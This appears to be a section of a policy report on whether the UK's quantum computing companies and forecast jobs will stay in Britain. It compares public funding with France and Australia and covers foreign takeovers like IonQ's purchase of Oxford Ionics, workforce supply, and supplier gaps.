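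The UK's claim to be first is true only in a narrow sense. The country may well be the first to announce a dedicated budget for buying large quantum computers after an open competition between designs. But Australia had already committed public money to a large quantum computer on its own soil in 2024. Australia and France had also signed agreements with named companies, while the UK had budgeted £1 billion but had no contract, specification or purchase date.

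## Whether the companies and jobs will stay in the UK

About 30,000 of the 126,100 jobs forecast for 2045 would be at quantum computing companies, and the rest would depend on what those companies and their workers spend in Britain. The UK has more quantum start-ups than any country except the US, but most are very small, and some of the most promising have been bought by foreign companies or are doing much of their growing abroad.

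### How big the sector is now

The most reliable employment figure comes from tax records, which the UK Quantum Skills Taskforce used to estimate that the sector had around 1,700 employees in 2022–23, with an average salary of about £50,000. That total includes sensors and networks, so it is consistent with the roughly 1,050 direct jobs in quantum computing implied by Oxford Economics' figures for 2023. The number has probably grown since. Quantinuum alone has more than 200 staff in London, Cambridge and Oxford, according to EconoTimes' *UK Selects Quantinuum to Develop and Operate Trapped-Ion Quantum Testbed* (2026). The CBI estimated 20,000 jobs, but it used a much broader list of companies and seems to have counted jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages.

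The number of companies also depends on the definition. *A New National Purpose*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute by Mökander, Ward-Jackson and colleagues (2025), counted 513 companies worldwide that work only on quantum technology, including 148 in the US and 64 in Britain. The UK government's web page for investors, *Quantum technologies*, gives a British total of over 180, presumably because it includes firms that also do other things.

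The typical UK quantum company had fewer than 50 employees in 2023. If the 64 specialist companies provided all 30,000 direct jobs in 2045, they would need about 470 staff each. More likely, a few companies would employ thousands and the rest would stay small. The forecast therefore depends heavily on where those few companies decide to expand.

The UK forecast for 2045 is also large by world standards, at nearly twice the number of people who worked for specialist quantum companies worldwide in 2025. UKTN reports that these companies had over 16,000 workers that year, up 14 per cent from the year before. (UKTN calls them all new workers, but the growth rate suggests that 16,000 is the total.)

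Investors put a record £337 million into UK quantum companies in 2024, according to Beauhurst's *The Quantum Leap*. Estimates of the world total for that year range from about $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion, so the UK's share was between 17 and 26 per cent. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Quantum strategy technical annexes* had set a target of 15 per cent by 2033, up from about 12 per cent. But world investment rose to $4.9 billion in 2025, and UK companies would have needed about £565 million that year for a 15 per cent share.

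Several British companies have since raised large sums. The June 2026 update of the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* lists £260 million for OQC, $160 million for Quantum Motion and $60 million for Nu Quantum. Universal Quantum raised $100 million in October. These four companies raised about £500 million in total. PsiQuantum, which has its roots in Bristol but is now growing mainly in the US, raised $1 billion (about £770 million) in a single round.

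### The funding gap with France and Australia

According to OQC, Oxford Economics found that UK funding per quantum hardware company was a tenth of that in competitors such as France and Australia. Mökander and colleagues put the UK's total public funding for quantum ahead of France's and Germany's, but the UK spreads the money thinly. Its largest award for hardware before 2026 was £30 million, which seven companies shared through a testbed competition.

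A per-company average also makes a country with many start-ups look worse. If half the British companies closed and the budget stayed the same, the gap would halve, even though the industry would be no better funded.

The table compares the main programmes. It assumes that companies share the money equally and that a euro is worth 86p.

| Programme | Public money per company | Length | Per year |
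|---|---|---|---|
| NQCC testbeds, 2024 | £4.3m | about one year | £4m |
| ProQure phase 1 | £12.7m | two years | £6m |
| PROQCIMA, France | up to £86m | eight years | up to £11m |
| PsiQuantum deal, Australia | £480m | no completion date | not known |

ProQure has narrowed the gap with France, whose yearly figure is now less than double the UK's. But the gap will probably widen again, because France is putting more money into fewer companies. A British company that won the maximum in both phases of ProQure would receive £89 million, slightly more than the French average, but the budget would cover only a few such awards. Australia's payment to one company is still nearly 40 times the average ProQure contract.

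The state-owned British Business Bank made the largest public investment in a single British quantum company when it put £100 million into OQC, separately from the £2 billion package. This was the bank's biggest direct investment ever, and the bank also put £40 million into Quantum Motion. It received shares in return, as Australia did from PsiQuantum, so these investments are more comparable to Australia's than a research contract would be. OQC has had more public money than the average French company can expect from PROQCIMA's original budget, but most other British companies have had far less.

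### Takeovers and growth abroad

In June 2025 the American company IonQ agreed to pay $1.08 billion for Oxford Ionics, which builds computers from charged atoms, as Menon (2025) reported in *IonQ ordered to keep key parts of Oxford Ionics in UK*. IonQ paid $10 million in cash and the rest in its own shares, according to Parameter's *IonQ stock surges 16% after $1 billion Oxford deal approval*.

Ministers allowed the deal that September under the National Security and Investment Act, with two conditions set out in the UK government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). The companies must:

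- host current and future generations of Oxford Ionics' hardware in the UK, so that it can be independently assessed for government programmes
- keep Oxford Ionics' science, engineering and infrastructure functions in the UK, including qualified staff and manufacturing capacity

Neither condition sets a minimum number of jobs, so IonQ could comply while doing most of its hiring in the US. There seem to be no public figures for the Oxford workforce since the takeover, so it is unclear whether it has grown or shrunk.

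Ministers used the same law in December 2025, when a US-owned company wanted to buy Oxford Nanoscience. Oxford Nanoscience makes the refrigerators that many quantum computers need, according to CMS's *Navigating UK investment screening rules amidst wave of investment in quantum technologies*. Both orders require certain hardware, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity to stay in the UK, partly to protect supplies for government programmes (Dechert, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, 2026).

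The Act covers takeovers, so it gives ministers no control over where an independent company opens its next site. PsiQuantum didn't need permission to expand mainly in the US. Universal Quantum, from Sussex, set up an office in Hamburg to win a large German contract, and is now building a computer for the German Aerospace Center. Ingham (2026) reports in *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding* that the company also committed to a research centre in Singapore as part of its October fundraising. The investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board was one of the leading investors. Universal Quantum is also expanding in the US.

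Universal Quantum is still based in Sussex, and the government's order keeps Oxford Ionics' research in the UK. So far, the main risk is to future jobs. A company might keep its original laboratory in Britain but put its factory and most of its new staff in the country that offered funding or the first big contract.

### The Tony Blair Institute's remedies

Mökander and colleagues blamed three weaknesses. British research is strong in basic science but does too little to solve the engineering problems that hold products back. Companies can't find enough early customers or enough investors willing to take large risks. The UK also has too few suppliers and specialist facilities. Tony Blair and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword.

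The government has since done some of what the institute recommended, though often in a weaker form.

| Recommendation, November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spend £200m on two or three large procurement competitions for UK-based companies | One competition so far, with over £140m shared by eleven companies |
| Consider promising to buy machines once companies have built them | Up to £1bn announced, but no contract |
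| Attract more high-risk investment | £140m from the British Business Bank for two companies |
| Hire a quantum procurement expert in each relevant department | A network of "Innovation Champions" for new technology in general |
| Give large companies tax relief for backing start-ups | Higher limits for existing schemes, which are for individual investors |

The biggest difference is how the government spread the money. The institute wanted "large bets", and its £200 million would have paid for competitions worth about £70 million to £100 million each. ProQure's first contracts are worth up to £14 million. Smaller contracts are reasonable while nobody knows which design will work, but they give a company less reason to build its factory in Britain.

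The institute also suggested that the UK back software, because software companies need less capital and are under less pressure to move or sell. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep companies in the UK, but software would probably bring fewer manufacturing and supply jobs than hardware.

Technology leaders including Oracle founder Larry Ellison back the institute (Booth, 2025, *Blair warns Britain risks falling behind in quantum computing*). The institute's economic case also relies on Oxford Economics' figures for jobs and productivity, so it isn't independent evidence for either.

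### Whether to fund foreign-owned companies

Sebastian Weidt, who co-founded Universal Quantum, argued in November 2026 that too much British contract money was going abroad. "Shouldn't our taxpayer money be spent on supporting what we have here?" he asked, according to Ingham. Universal Quantum competes for these contracts, but Weidt is right that foreign companies have won a good share of them. Three of the seven winners of the 2024 testbed competition (Infleqtion, QuEra and Rigetti) are headquartered in the US. If the seven shared the £30 million equally, those three received about £13 million. IonQ has since bought a fourth winner, Oxford Ionics. ProQure's first eleven companies include Diraq, from Australia, and Quantinuum, headquartered in Colorado.

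However, much of this money pays for work in Britain. The testbed winners do most of the project work in the UK, according to Physics World's *Quantum testbeds provide gateway to large-scale quantum computing*. Quantinuum's ProQure project also involves two British companies, Nu Quantum and Riverlane. Official statistics count output in the country where people produce it, so an engineer working for IonQ in Oxford adds as much to UK jobs and GVA as one working for a British company.

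Ownership matters more when a company decides where to expand. UKRI's *Quantum Missions pilot competition* describes a grant to Infleqtion's British arm to upgrade its machine, and says the results will be used "across Infleqtion's global quantum computing portfolio". British money will therefore help improve machines that the company may build outside the UK. A British-owned company could also build abroad, but its managers and most experienced engineers are more likely to be in the UK when it chooses a site for a factory.

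Excluding foreign companies would also have drawbacks. Universal Quantum has its German contract because Germany was willing to buy from a British company that opened an office there. ProQure similarly requires foreign winners to do most of the work in the UK. If every government bought only from domestic companies, British ones would lose many potential customers. The UK produces only about 3.4 per cent of world output, so an industry with 30,000 direct jobs would have to export a lot.

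Foreign companies have also announced investments of their own, some much firmer than others.

| Company | Investment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Infleqtion | 100-qubit computer at the NQCC | Delivered, under a public programme |
| Rigetti | 36-qubit computer at the NQCC | Delivered |
| IonQ | Keeping Oxford Ionics' research and manufacturing capacity in the UK | Legally required |
| IonQ | 256-qubit computer in Cambridge, and a headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Announced |
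| Quantinuum | Larger UK research operations | Planned |
| Rigetti | Up to $100m, including a computer with over 1,000 qubits | Intended |

At the NQCC, Infleqtion has also assembled an array of 256 atoms, the largest of its kind in the UK, according to the NQCC's *Quantum computing testbeds*.

Rigetti's $100 million investment is the least certain. Kendall called it a "strong and immediate vote of confidence", but Rigetti (2026) said only that it "intends to invest up to" that amount. It expects to take three or four years to install the computer. The company warned shareholders that its plans might change, and listed its ability to win government contracts among the risks. The investment may therefore depend partly on British public money.

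Most of these announcements are about installing computers, which a small team can run. The jobs forecast depends much more on research centres and factories.

### Where 30,000 workers would come from

If Oxford Economics' most optimistic figures are right and 24 per cent of the jobs are in the industry itself, quantum computing companies would have to add about 490 jobs a year until 2034 and then about 2,200 a year until 2045. The UK funded just over 570 quantum PhDs between 2014 and 2023, and the government has promised at least 1,000 more between 2024 and 2034, or about 100 a year. If it kept funding them at that rate, the total would reach about 2,700 by 2045, enough to fill 9 per cent of the 30,000 industry jobs. Some of those people will stay in universities, move abroad or work on sensors.

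But many of the jobs won't need a PhD. The Taskforce expects engineers and technicians to outnumber quantum specialists as companies grow. About 1.2 million people in the UK already work in occupations it considers relevant, such as electronics and software engineering, and 30,000 is 2.5 per cent of them. Enough people have roughly the right background, but quantum companies would have to hire them from other employers that are also short of engineers.

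Few courses teach engineers the quantum knowledge they need for particular jobs, so companies have to provide much of that training themselves. The Taskforce thought this could be especially hard for small companies. It also thought the sector underused apprenticeships. It knew of only a few, although it identified five jobs in high demand that apprentices could learn, such as electronics technician and mechanical engineer. Some engineers may also be put off by thinking they need to know a lot of quantum physics.

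Internships can help, but only on a small scale. The Taskforce pointed to a space industry scheme that has placed over 500 students in ten years, more than a third of whom went on to work in the sector. At that rate, the government's 100 quantum internships would produce about 35 recruits.

Specialists are harder to replace. Companies have been hiring senior academics who would otherwise be training the next generation. The Taskforce concluded that the UK would have to recruit abroad as well as train more people at home. Employers complained about the upfront cost of visas, but the Taskforce found no analysis showing that the cost reduced migration. Recruiting abroad would also do more to meet the jobs forecast than hiring from another British employer, because it wouldn't leave a vacancy in the UK.

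### Facilities and suppliers

Small companies can rarely afford their own equipment for making quantum chips or packaging them (connecting and enclosing them so that they work in a finished machine). Mökander and colleagues listed chip-making and packaging among the UK's main gaps. The Royal Academy of Engineering's infrastructure review raised many of the same manufacturing problems, according to the Taskforce. The review also recommended better coordination, because researchers and companies struggle to find out which facilities exist and how to use them. Better coordination would be cheap, but it wouldn't create facilities the country lacks.

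The government has started to fill one gap with £51.2 million for a National Cryogenics Facility at Daresbury, in north-west England, to develop the cooling that many designs need. The money comes from UKRI's separate Infrastructure Fund, but it equals more than half of the £90 million for infrastructure in the March package, so a facility for a single technology can use up a large part of such a budget.

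The UK is also short of suppliers. Mökander and colleagues counted 513 British companies in the wider quantum industry, including makers of lasers and cooling equipment, compared with 1,128 in Germany, 689 in Canada and 658 in France. (They also gave 513 as the number of specialist quantum companies in the world, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.)

Even if every quantum computing company stayed, a shortage of UK suppliers could mean fewer jobs than forecast. Oxford Economics expects each £1 of GVA in the industry to support another £1.90 elsewhere in the UK economy. The CBI found a much smaller effect in today's quantum sector, where companies generate £840 million and support £860 million elsewhere, or about £1.02 for each £1. At the CBI's ratio, the 30,000 direct jobs would support about 52,000 others instead of 96,000, making about 82,000 in total. The CBI's figures include software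 and sensor companies, which may buy less from suppliers than companies that build large computers. But for the total to reach 100,000 jobs, the companies building those computers would have to buy much of their equipment in Britain.
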